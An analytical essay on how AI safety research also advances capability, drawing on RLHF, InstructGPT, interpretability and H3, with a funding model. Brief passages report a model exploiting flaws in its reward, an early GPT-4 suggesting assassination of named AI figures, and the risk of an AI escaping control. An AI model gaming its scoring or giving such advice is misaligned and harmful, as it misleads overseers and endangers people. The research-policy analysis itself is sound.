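# Joint production of safety and capability in research portfolios

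## What joint production is and why it matters for directing research

Economists use the term joint production for an activity that yields two or more outputs that nobody can fully separate, as some research does. Suppose a foundation that worries about pandemics pays virologists to engineer viruses for use in vaccines. The work yields better vaccines, but also methods for engineering viruses, which somebody who wants to start a pandemic can read about too. Sandbrink (2023), in *Panoptic dual-use management*, studied cases including viral engineering for vaccine design and for gene therapy, and found that such advances can create new ways to engineer pathogens and make them accessible to non-specialists. Whether the foundation made a pandemic less likely depends on how much the vaccines lower the risk and how much the methods raise it.

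Plans to develop protective technology before dangerous technology usually start by dividing research into work to fund and work to slow down or leave alone. Vaccine engineering fits both categories, as does some AI research. For example, developers trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to make them safer, and the training also made the products more useful.

### Fixed and variable proportions

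The textbook example of joint production is the sheep, which gives wool and mutton. Under fixed proportions, the outputs come in a set ratio. If every sheep yields 4 kilograms of wool and 20 of mutton, the farmer can only decide how many sheep to keep. A kilogram of wool then has no production cost of its own, because the farmer can't produce more wool without also producing more mutton. Under variable proportions, the farmer can change the ratio, say by switching to a woollier breed. Wool then has its own cost, which is what the farmer must spend to produce one more kilogram while keeping mutton constant.

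The same distinction applies to a research line, meaning a body of research with a common method or aim that a funder can support or stop as a unit. If its outputs come in fixed proportions, the funder can only fund more or less of the whole package. If the proportions vary, the funder can also pay to improve the mix. The mix looks adjustable for wild animal vaccines. Some researchers have proposed viral vaccines that spread by themselves through an animal population, which would be cheap but would create an obvious biosecurity risk. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests non-viral delivery as a safer alternative or, if a virus has to carry the vaccine, modifications that it cannot pass on. Either choice would presumably cost more than a self-spreading vaccine but give a better ratio of benefit to risk. Asteroid deflection looks closer to fixed proportions, since a spacecraft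 that can push an asteroid off a collision course can, by the same physics, push another one onto it.

A research portfolio is the set of research lines that a funder, laboratory or society pays for, together with the share of funding each receives. Comparing these lines requires distinguishing their safety output from their capability output. The safety output of a line is the amount by which it lowers the hazard at a given level of capability. For example, permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began to put on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, make unauthorised use less likely and leave the bomb as powerful as before. Their safety output may have been small, since Sandberg mentions that the military resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. The capability output is the amount by which a line brings hazardous capability forward or increases it, as a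 cheaper way to assemble a viral genome would. Research with both outputs is dual-output research. Spillback is the flow of results, tools, people or money from protective research into hazardous capability, as when an engineer leaves a vaccine laboratory for a weapons programme.

Both outputs should be measured counterfactually, by comparing what happens with the project to what would have happened without it. If a rival laboratory would have published the same viral method a month later, the project's capability output is getting the method one month earlier. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes a case where timing matters much more. A philanthropist's grants make science more effective, which brings forward a discovery that lets individuals build powerful bioweapons. Without the grants, the discovery would have come later. If AI had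 supplied a defence by then, withholding the grants would have averted the harm altogether.

### Differential technological development

Joint production most directly complicates differential technological development, the policy of speeding protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He argues that a technology with large commercial potential will probably be developed even if governments ban it, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanomachines could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and possibly in what order. Bostrom therefore wants defences against offensive nanotechnology in place before many independent powers have it, and wants vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance while biological weapons are delayed for as long as possible.

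In two places, Bostrom considers technologies that can both harm and protect. Bostrom first calls developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective", unless a responsible country makes them, in which case they help by widening that country's lead. This sets the dividing line at a one-to-one ratio, but Bostrom gives no unit for measuring offence or defence. Bostrom later discusses superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, and lists it among the technologies especially worth promoting despite its dangers. The reasons given are that humanity will have to face those dangers eventually and that an early superintelligence could help against other threats, including nanotechnology.

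Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that step. If superintelligence helps offence more than defence, it makes the nanotechnology problem worse. Nielsen also suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and wonders whether people sort technologies by whichever danger they are discussing at the time. I think this is a serious worry, because the policy consists entirely of such sorting.

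Nielsen's examples include the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed. Many analysts argued that a shield, though it looks purely defensive, would make a country more willing to strike first because it would be safe from retaliation. That is a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car ahead more closely. It differs from joint production because the shield's danger comes from how a government behaves once it has one, whereas the vaccine laboratory's methods are hazardous even if nobody who funded them changes their behaviour.

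Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for research funders and regulators: use the ways in which technologies reduce one another's risks, by affecting which comes first. For this to work, somebody must be able to foresee a technology's impact and also to change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four categories:

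- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to reduce its harm, as carbon capture does for a coal plant.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is.
- Substitute technologies give similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does.

One technology can belong to two of these categories. A later revision of the paper's abstract refers to reducing "a specific risk across a technology portfolio" and presents the approach as one way to generate options that then need a fuller assessment. Naming the risk helps with a technology that protects against one danger and adds to another, but not with vaccine engineering, where both outputs affect the same risk. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version, renames the approach but keeps the same categories. Sandberg, a co-author,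 addresses mixed cases more directly, saying that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often both good and bad.

Doubts about sorting predate the policy. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that helpful and dangerous techniques are so close that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann allowed that military secrecy might keep them apart for about five years. Clancy replies that several years could matter a lot if AI is about to transform society. A funder can therefore accept that two outputs are inseparable in the long run and still care which arrives first.

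### How growth models divide researchers

Economists who model growth and catastrophe have mostly assumed that each researcher produces one kind of output. In Charles Jones's 2016 model, inventors work on either ordinary consumption technology or lifesaving technology. Consumption is harmless in that model except that it competes with lifesaving for people and money. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019, often cited as 2020) keeps the two sectors but makes consumption dangerous, and presents this as a formal version of Bostrom's idea.

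The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Forecasts that Clancy reports give a feel for the scale. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record on short-term questions, put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity at 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. That implies a hazard rate of roughly 0.05% a year in the second half of the century. In Aschenbrenner's model the hazard rate δ depends on total consumption C and total safety goods H:

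δ = δ₀ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ₀ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard and β how strongly safety goods lower it. The chance of surviving to a given date is e raised to minus the sum of the hazard up to then. Ideas make each sector more productive, and scientists make ideas:

growth in consumption ideas: dA/dt = S_A^λ × A^φ

growth in safety ideas: dB/dt = S_B^λ × B^φ

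A and B are the two stocks of ideas, and S_A and S_B are the numbers of scientists working on each. S_A + S_B cannot exceed the total number of scientists. The exponents λ and φ determine how quickly the returns to research diminish.

If society keeps fixed shares of its scientists and workers in each sector, the hazard rate falls towards zero when β is larger than ε, settles at a constant when they are equal, and grows without limit when ε is larger. But society can also change these shares. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the best allocation shifts towards safety, a change Clancy calls the "pivot to safety". When β is at least as large as ε and the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the share of scientists working on consumption technology shrinks towards zero.

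The one-output assumption is in the two equations for ideas, where S_B does not appear in the equation for A and S_A does not appear in the equation for B. Moving a scientist from consumption to safety therefore always slows the growth of A and speeds the growth of B. There is no spillback, so a pivot to safety cannot backfire through the research itself. Aschenbrenner's consumption goods do have two effects, since people enjoy them and they raise the hazard, but each scientist's work has only one. That simplification is reasonable in a paper about growth over centuries, but it leaves out the difficulty a funder faces in choosing between research lines, which is that a single line may advance both safety and capability.

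The hazard formula also implies that equal advances in C and H, Bostrom's "neutral" case, are neutral only when ε equals β, which Aschenbrenner describes as a knife-edge case. Doubling both C and H multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(ε−β), so the hazard rises by about 15% if ε exceeds β by 0.2 and falls by about 13% if β exceeds ε by the same amount.

### State risk and step risk

State risk has a hazard rate that depends only on the current level of technology, so it accumulates for as long as that level is in use. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear arsenals on alert adds another year's chance of an accidental war. Step risk comes from moving to a new level of technology, however fast the move is made. The first run of an AI that could escape human control is one example, and delaying it from 2030 to 2040 would not by itself make it safer.

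Bostrom's case for early superintelligence relies on the difference between state risk and step risk, though it doesn't use those terms. Sandberg describes the same reasoning. Moving to a world with advanced AI is risky, but staying in the present vulnerable state carries a continuing risk, which is a reason for a "cautious but speedy approach". Sandberg adds that whether the argument is correct remains widely debated. In a hypothetical case where the present state carries a risk of 0.2% a year and the new technology would end it, arriving ten years sooner avoids about 2 percentage points of state risk. If the transition itself carries a 5% step risk, arriving sooner doesn't change that risk unless the extra decade would have gone into safety research that lowers it.

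The value of a capability output therefore depends on the kind of risk it affects. Developing a technology sooner can be beneficial if it ends an existing state risk, a possibility central to later work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), but it adds years of exposure if it creates a new one. When the main danger is a step risk, the important factor is how much safety research gets done before the step.

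### Feeding capability and needing it

People often confuse the claim that safety research contributes to capability with the claim that it depends on capability. The first means that the research's results, tools or people end up making the dangerous technology stronger. The second means that safety research cannot get far until the technology itself has advanced.

Sandberg offers encryption designed to withstand quantum computers as a clear example of differential technological development. Cryptographers could work on it before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the old codes, and the new codes do not help anyone build one. Locks for nuclear weapons required the weapons to exist but did not increase their explosive power. Vaccine engineering contributes to capability, though much of it can proceed before more dangerous techniques are developed.

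In AI, safety research can both depend on capability and advance it. A team that wants to learn how to supervise a system more able than its supervisors needs something close to such a system to study, and a method that makes the system easier to steer may also make it more valuable to sell. Where research advances capability without depending on it, a funder can look for work that yields more safety relative to capability, or limit the spread of results that advance capability, and slower capability progress does little to hold back the safety work. Where research depends on capability without advancing it, the funder may do better to hold some money back until the technology is ready to study. Where both are true, slowing capability also slows the safety research, but the safety research speeds up capability and so leaves less time to finish the safety work.

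A laboratory can show that its safety team needs stronger models without showing that building them lowers the risk. Similarly, a critic who traces a safety result into a commercial product still has to show that other research could have provided the same protection while contributing less to capability.

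## Tracing how protective research reaches hazardous capability

Before a funder can compare a research line's safety output with its capability output, somebody has to find out what the line produces and where those outputs go. The first step is to list everything the line yields, including papers, code, data, trained models, computing infrastructure, skilled people and public attention. The next is to ask how each item could reach hazardous capability, who would have to act for that to happen, and whether there is evidence that anybody did.

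Most of the routes worth checking come from *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for governments and foundations that fund AI alignment, meaning work to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Its goal is for safeguards to advance quickly relative to dangerous capabilities. The paper describes four ways an alignment project could instead advance dangerous capabilities more than safeguards, a risk it calls the "relative progress problem".

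### Five routes to check

The easiest research output to trace is an idea that someone reuses. Interpretability researchers, who study what a trained neural network computes internally, may learn why a certain design works, and an engineer can use that knowledge to build a better one. Guest and colleagues doubt that this matters much overall, because so many people are already deliberately trying to build more capable systems. Their argument is about the average project, so a funder still has to examine the particular one.

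Safety work can also help fund capability research. A method that makes a model safer often makes it more useful, and a developer who trusts a model will sell it for more purposes. If a law requires AI decisions to be explainable, better interpretability lets developers sell models for those decisions. The revenue pays for the next, larger training run. It also attracts rivals, as when Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so a more useful model speeds up AI research directly.

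Resources meant for safety can go to capability instead. An applicant may describe capability research as safety research, sometimes sincerely, since reasonable people disagree about which is which and both kinds of research need the same computers and skills. Guest and colleagues worry most about large programmes with vague definitions, such as a proposed but loosely sketched "Manhattan project for AI safety".

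Protective research can also contribute to hazardous capability by drawing interest to the field, though this route is harder to trace. Anyone who warns that AI could be extremely dangerous also implies that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners decide to build it. Concern about large-scale AI risk played some part in the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. Now that AI is widely known, one more warning probably adds little interest.

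Besides these four, a funder should account for people who change employers or tasks. Someone who learns to train large models on a safety team can train them for a product team the next year, bringing skills that aren't in any paper.

Distinguishing the routes matters because a remedy for one may not address another. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, though they admit that secrecy makes the findings harder to check. Such limits restrict the flow of ideas, but a company that keeps a safety method secret and uses it in its own product still collects the revenue.

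### Learning from human feedback

The most disputed case began with a way to train a program for a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, which a programmer normally has to define in advance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people instead. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program then trains to score well with the reward model, while the person goes on comparing new clips. The predicted chance of each choice is

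P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If R₁ is larger by 1, the model expects the person to pick clip 1 about 73% of the time. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting to train systems without a hand-written reward. A program with a hand-written reward often satisfies the formula without doing what its designers intended, which they connected to worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They also wanted to extend reinforcement learning to the many tasks for which nobody can specify a reward. The safety benefit and the added capability come from the same property of the method.

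Paul Christiano has since described the project as a first step. In 2017 most researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. A working version would let people study the failures and then build more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help humans judge work that humans cannot judge alone.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had learned only to predict the next word of a text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 further, producing InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters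 (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The safety results were mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Its scores on tests of bias did not significantly improve, and when the prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues warned that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse.

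Human feedback seems mainly to have made GPT-3's existing ability easier to use, so the preference result doesn't amount to a hundredfold gain in ability. The raters were judging answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted the model to do as they asked, and GPT-3 had never been trained for that. The improvement was commercially very valuable. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. An early blog post, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work to "even purely capabilities focused folks".

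OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with human feedback, in November 2022, and analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In 2023 Christiano defended the earlier research against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that human feedback had not yet contributed much to revenue, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted it eventually. He added that safety researchers were few and were not trying to speed anything up, so they probably accounted for a small part of total progress. He later guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

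A critic replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, because it raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic credited most of that effect to human feedback, saying it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano disagreed, arguing that ChatGPT caused excitement because it could hold a conversation, anyone could try it, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020. He thought a chatbot that only imitated good dialogues would have caused much the same excitement.

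The $10 billion seemed smaller once the two compared definitions. The critic was counting all investment in AI, roughly $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so ChatGPT added 2% to 5%, an estimate Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both guesses cover the whole product. The critic attributed at least half of its impact to human feedback, which would therefore account for 4 to 16 weeks. If Christiano is right about imitation, human feedback's share is close to zero.

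Two inconclusive comparisons bear on that share. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers, then a similar one trained with a reward model. Christiano judged the improvement real but modest, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that the critic called it economically unviable. Some observers believed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, but this was a guess, and others blamed poor training data. If the guess was right, human feedback was commercially valuable because it prevented bad answers, so the safety output itself sold the product. There is good evidence that human feedback helped to fund capability, but very little about how much it contributed.

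### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Reused ideas are easier to trace, since engineers often cite what they borrow. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every word in a text with every other, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead keep a running summary, which takes much less computation for long texts, but until 2022 they were noticeably worse at predicting language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used interpretability research to find out why.

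Interpretability researchers had found "induction heads" in Transformers, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. They argued that these heads explain most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Fu and colleagues built small tests of this copying skill. On one, a Transformer scored 100% and two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. The failures suggested that state space models had trouble remembering particular words and comparing words across a text. Fu and colleagues' new design, H3, has a component for each of these tasks and also scored 100%.

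They then trained the designs on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A Transformer of the same size scored 20.6.

| State space design | Alone | With two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (earlier) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

In the "alone" column, H3 closes most of the gap with the Transformer, and the diagnosis from interpretability plausibly deserves much of the credit. But only the mixed designs beat the Transformer, and the earlier design does almost as well there, with an advantage of 0.8 to H3's 1.0. Fu and colleagues had other influences too, taking the component that compares words from an older form of attention and reusing an older test. H3's speed on long texts came from FlashConv, an algorithm developed in separate work on hardware to run such models efficiently on graphics chips.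 The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) identifies FlashConv as a direct ancestor of later software of this kind, so at least some of H3's lasting influence did not come from interpretability.

Guest and colleagues give the example of Hyena, H3's successor, whose developers they quote as writing that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. But the full sentence, in Hazy Research's *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), credits three bodies of research and lists interpretability last. The version on the Ermon Group blog cites eight individual works, three of them on interpretability. The technical paper, *Hyena Hierarchy* by Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), confirms that interpretability influenced the work. They used tests from interpretability research to help choose their design, which matched a Transformer of about 350 million parameters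 with roughly 20% less computing. The saving almost vanished at the smaller size they tested, and they trained no language model above a billion parameters.

The ideas did reach a commercial developer, Together AI, which worked with the same researchers and presented its StripedHyena model as a continuation of H3 and Hyena. So each step in this chain occurred, but the resulting hazardous capability looks small. Whether people count the episode as a harm depends on what they want from the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field, presents better state space models as one of the field's achievements.

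### Step-by-step supervision and the negative alignment tax

A developer training a model to solve mathematics problems can reward it for a correct final answer or for each correct step. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that rewarding steps worked better, and argued that it was also safer because the model learns to reason in a way that people endorse and can follow more easily. A model rewarded only for final answers may instead learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

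A safety method's alignment tax is the performance a model loses when developers use the method. A high tax discourages them from using it. Step supervision improved performance, so its tax was negative, and the OpenAI team hoped that this would lead more developers to adopt it. They did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

Human feedback is a less clear example. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension and translation, which is a positive tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's training data. But the hired raters much preferred InstructGPT's answers, so the sign of the tax depends on whether one measures test scores or raters' preferences.

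Some alignment researchers object that the term credits safety with gains that come from something else. Human feedback teaches a model whatever the raters reward. If they rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm, the model would probably be more useful, so the part of the training that prevents harm probably makes it less useful. GPT-4's training supports this. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and only then to be harmless. A tester who used the version between the two stages reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however heinous. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Human feedback can therefore produce safety and capability in variable proportions, and a funder can pay for harmlessness training without paying for helpfulness training.

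A negative tax makes a method more likely to be adopted, but it also means that the method increases capability. Step supervision may have contributed in this way to reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI published its work on step supervision in 2023 and released o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. Some commentators have treated o1 as evidence that rewarding each step makes models more capable, but OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation for o1 that the model used step supervision. The case for a link rests on the timing and on the same company having done both, which is enough to list the route as possible but not to count it as an established case.

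*Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) makes a more modest use of the 2023 result. It describes a system that answers financial questions and cites the result in support of a program that checks the system's arithmetic and sources. The program was meant to make more of the answers correct. It runs while the system is answering and plays no part in training, so the paper borrows the principle of checking steps but not the training method.

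### Two ways to get the tracing wrong

Someone who traced only published ideas through citations would find H3 but miss most of what happened with human feedback. The team that first applied human feedback to language models at OpenAI had to build infrastructure for training them, and that infrastructure stayed in the company. Christiano considers the involvement of safety-minded people in training language models a better argument against the work than human feedback itself.

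Review before publication also misses how findings are used inside a company. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has explained that the company considers no research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capability, and has a formal procedure for difficult cases. This controls what leaves the company, but an unpublished finding can still reach colleagues who are training the next model, and outsiders will see no sign of it.

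Citations can also overstate influence, because researchers cite work that merely resembles their own. Asking what the borrowed idea changed helps identify real influence. For H3, interpretability supplied a test that exposed a weakness, which the new design fixed. For the financial checker, the citation may only have justified a choice the researchers would have made anyway.

The other common error is to label a project by its researchers' motive. The 2017 work on human feedback had both a safety motive and a capability motive, stated in the same introduction. Anthropic's interpretability researchers hoped to make AI safer, whereas the designers of H3 wanted a better language model, so sorting by motive would separate the two projects and hide what passed between them. Motive is also a poor guide to safety output. Christiano defends human feedback but rejects the assumption that any progress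 on it is progress on alignment, and he wants each project to show which failure it addresses.

### A completed checklist

InstructGPT is a good project to practise on because OpenAI published so much about it. The last column separates what is documented from what is only plausible.

| Item | Entry for InstructGPT | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A published method, models that follow instructions, ranked answers, and staff who know how to do the training | Documented |
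| Safety output | Fewer invented facts (21% against 41%) and about 25% fewer toxic outputs after a request to be respectful; no significant gain on bias | Measured by Ouyang and colleagues on 2022 models |
| Direct hazard | More toxic than GPT-3 when told to be biased; easier to misuse | Toxicity measured; wider misuse plausible |
| Reused ideas | OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback | Documented; how much it contributed is in dispute |
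| Revenue | Hired raters preferred its answers to customers' prompts, and the extra training cost little; ChatGPT's success then drew investment and rivals | Preference and cost documented; estimates of the acceleration are guesses |
| Diverted resources | OpenAI's alignment team spent its time improving answers to customers' prompts | Documented; whether this was a diversion depends on how much it helps with more dangerous systems |
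| Interest | At least one commentator recommended the work to capability researchers | Weak |
| People | By publication, Amanda Askell had moved to Anthropic, which also trains models on human feedback, and Christiano to the Alignment Research Center, which studies alignment | Moves documented; effects unknown |
| Unpublished outputs | Infrastructure and know-how inside OpenAI | Plausible; outsiders cannot measure it |
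| Counterfactual effect | Depends on how soon another developer would have done the same | Open |

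## Adding the second output to a model of directed research

InstructGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3 and was also a better product. A growth model in which each researcher produces one kind of output has no room for a project like that, but two extra terms make room for it. Let R_S be a year's spending on safety research and R_C a year's spending on capability research. Then:

growth in safety knowledge = a × R_S + b × R_C

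growth in capability = c × R_S + d × R_C

The coefficient a is the safety knowledge that a unit of spending on safety research yields, and d is the capability that a unit of spending on capability research yields. The coefficient b measures how much capability research improves safety, which can happen when an engineer who wants a reliable product finds out how to stop it from inventing facts. The coefficient c measures spillback from safety research to capability. In Aschenbrenner's equations for ideas, b and c are zero.

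This model is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has estimated its four coefficients. It treats them as constant, although safety research on AI may become more productive as the systems improve.

The coefficients are counterfactual, and they depend on the time horizon. If von Neumann was right that useful and harmful techniques cannot be kept separate for long, c is small in the first year or two and grows as people outside the safety teams start using the results. A funder worried about the next three years should then use different values for the same project than one worried about the next thirty.

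### The range of ratios a funder can reach

By dividing the budget, a funder steers the ratio of safety growth to capability growth. If a share s of the budget goes to safety research, the ratio is

(a × s + b × (1 − s)) / (c × s + d × (1 − s))

The ratio equals b/d when s is 0 and a/c when s is 1. In between, it is a weighted average of the two, where the weight on a/c is the share of capability growth that comes from safety research. Therefore, no division of the budget can push the ratio below b/d or above a/c.

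A farmer with two breeds of sheep is in the same position. The farmer can't change the proportions of wool and mutton that each breed produces, but can change the flock's proportions by keeping more of one breed. The flock's ratio of wool to mutton can't exceed that of the woollier breed. Similarly, a funder who wants a ratio above a/c has to find a new research line or change how an existing one works.

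When c is 0, safety research is purely protective and the ratio has no upper limit. Work on encryption that withstands quantum computers comes close to this case.

At the other extreme, a/c equals b/d, so every division of the budget gives the same ratio of safety to capability. Policy can then change the speed of progress but not its direction. Suppose capability research has b = 0.1 and d = 1, and a laboratory relabels some slower capability work as safety research, with a = 0.05 and c = 0.5. Both ratios are 0.1. Moving money into the relabelled work slows safety and capability by the same proportion. Someone who tracked only capability might mistake this slowdown for success.

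### Moving money and adding money

Suppose that a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.2 and d = 1, so a dollar of safety research yields a fifth as much capability as a dollar of capability research. The ratio of safety growth to capability growth can then range from 0.1 to 5. Suppose also that the budget is 1, say $1 billion a year, and 5% of it goes to safety research. Safety knowledge grows by 1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.145 a year and capability by 0.2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 0.96, a ratio of about 0.15. Almost two thirds of the safety growth comes from capability research, because capability research receives 95% of the budget.

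A funder could raise the safety share to 15% by moving $100 million out of capability research. Alternatively, the funder could find another $100 million for safety research and keep the capability budget unchanged. The table gives both options and repeats them with c = 0.5.

| Yearly spending on safety and capability research | Safety growth | Capability growth (c = 0.2) | Ratio (c = 0.2) | Capability growth (c = 0.5) | Ratio (c = 0.5) |
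|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m and $950m | 0.145 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.975 | 0.15 |
| $150m and $850m (money moved) | 0.235 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.925 | 0.25 |
| $150m and $950m (money added) | 0.245 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 1.025 | 0.24 |

Both options raise the ratio by similar amounts, but they have opposite effects on capability growth. Moving an amount m changes capability growth by (c − d) × m, so it slows capability whenever c is smaller than d. Adding m changes it by c × m, so any spillback speeds capability up. Because the units of safety and capability are arbitrary, only changes in the ratio are informative, not a single value such as 0.27. The ratio also doesn't determine the hazard rate, which depends on how strongly each output affects the danger.

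As with money, the source of safety compute matters. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged unless the safety work itself spills over.

Adding money can still be worthwhile even when it speeds up capability. Suppose a dangerous system becomes possible once capability has grown by 10 units, and c is 0.2. At the original budget that takes 10.4 years, and researchers have gained 1.5 units of safety knowledge by then. Moving the money gives them 11.4 years and 2.7 units, and adding it gives them 10.2 years and 2.5 units. If the danger is a step risk, it depends on the safety knowledge available at the step, so adding money is nearly as good as moving it, even though the step comes about two and a half months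 sooner than at the original budget. With c = 0.5 the step comes six months sooner, but researchers still reach it with 2.4 units instead of 1.5. The dispute between Christiano and his critic over ChatGPT was about weeks of acceleration, but a funder also needs to know how much safety knowledge researchers will have at the step.

If c is larger than d, even moving money from capability research to safety research speeds up capability growth. Human feedback may have been an example, if the critic was right about how much investment it drew, because the extra training cost so little. With c = 1.5, raising the safety share from 5% to 15% increases capability growth from 1.025 to 1.075. The ratio of safety growth to capability growth still rises, from 0.14 to 0.22, because safety growth increases proportionally more.

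Spillback has little effect on the ratio while safety research is a small part of the total. At a 15% share, reducing spillback from c = 0.2 to zero raises the ratio from 0.27 to 0.28, while making safety research 20% more productive without changing its spillback raises it to 0.30. The productivity gain also helps more if c starts at 0.5, but with c = 0.2, removing spillback helps more once safety research takes about half the budget. A funder who rejects a productive research line because it has some spillback, and funds a less productive one with less spillback, may therefore end up with a worse ratio.

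### Subsidies and taxes

A government that subsidises safety research also subsidises some capability. With c = 0.2, a grant that adds $100 million of safety research yields as much capability as $20 million of capability research, and with c = 0.5, as much as $50 million. A tax that removes $100 million of capability research also removes as much safety knowledge as $10 million of safety research would have produced.

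A government that uses both policies can cancel the spillback by removing c/d dollars of capability research for every dollar it adds to safety research, which keeps capability growing at its old rate. When c is 0.2, a $100 million safety grant requires a $20 million cut to capability research, and safety growth rises by 0.098, slightly less than the 0.1 from the grant alone. When c is 0.5, the cut is $50 million and safety growth rises by 0.095. The cost of raising safety growth this way corresponds to the farmer's cost of one more kilogram of wool with mutton held constant.

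Few funders can do both. A foundation can rarely cut anyone else's capability budget, so the last row of the table describes its grants. The row above describes a laboratory that moves researchers and computers from one team to another. The same safety project can therefore slow capability if a laboratory funds it from its capability budget, but speed capability up if a foundation funds it.

Both policies also require someone to decide what counts as safety research. A tax credit for anything with that label would give companies a reason to relabel capability work, and each relabelled project would lower the average a, raise the average c, or both.

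### Clean and dirty research

Economists have studied a close relative of this problem in energy. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy where scientists choose each period whether to improve clean machines or dirty ones, and production with dirty machines damages the environment. The average quality A of each sector's machines follows

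A_j(t) = (1 + γ × η_j × s_j) × A_j(t − 1)

where j is the clean or the dirty sector, s_j is the share of scientists who work there, η_j is their chance of success and γ is the size of each improvement. The dirty sector starts ahead and has the larger market, so it attracts all the research and gets further ahead, until the environment collapses. A subsidy for clean research can prevent this. If clean energy is a close enough substitute for dirty energy, the subsidy can even be temporary, because once clean technology leads, scientists choose it for the profits.

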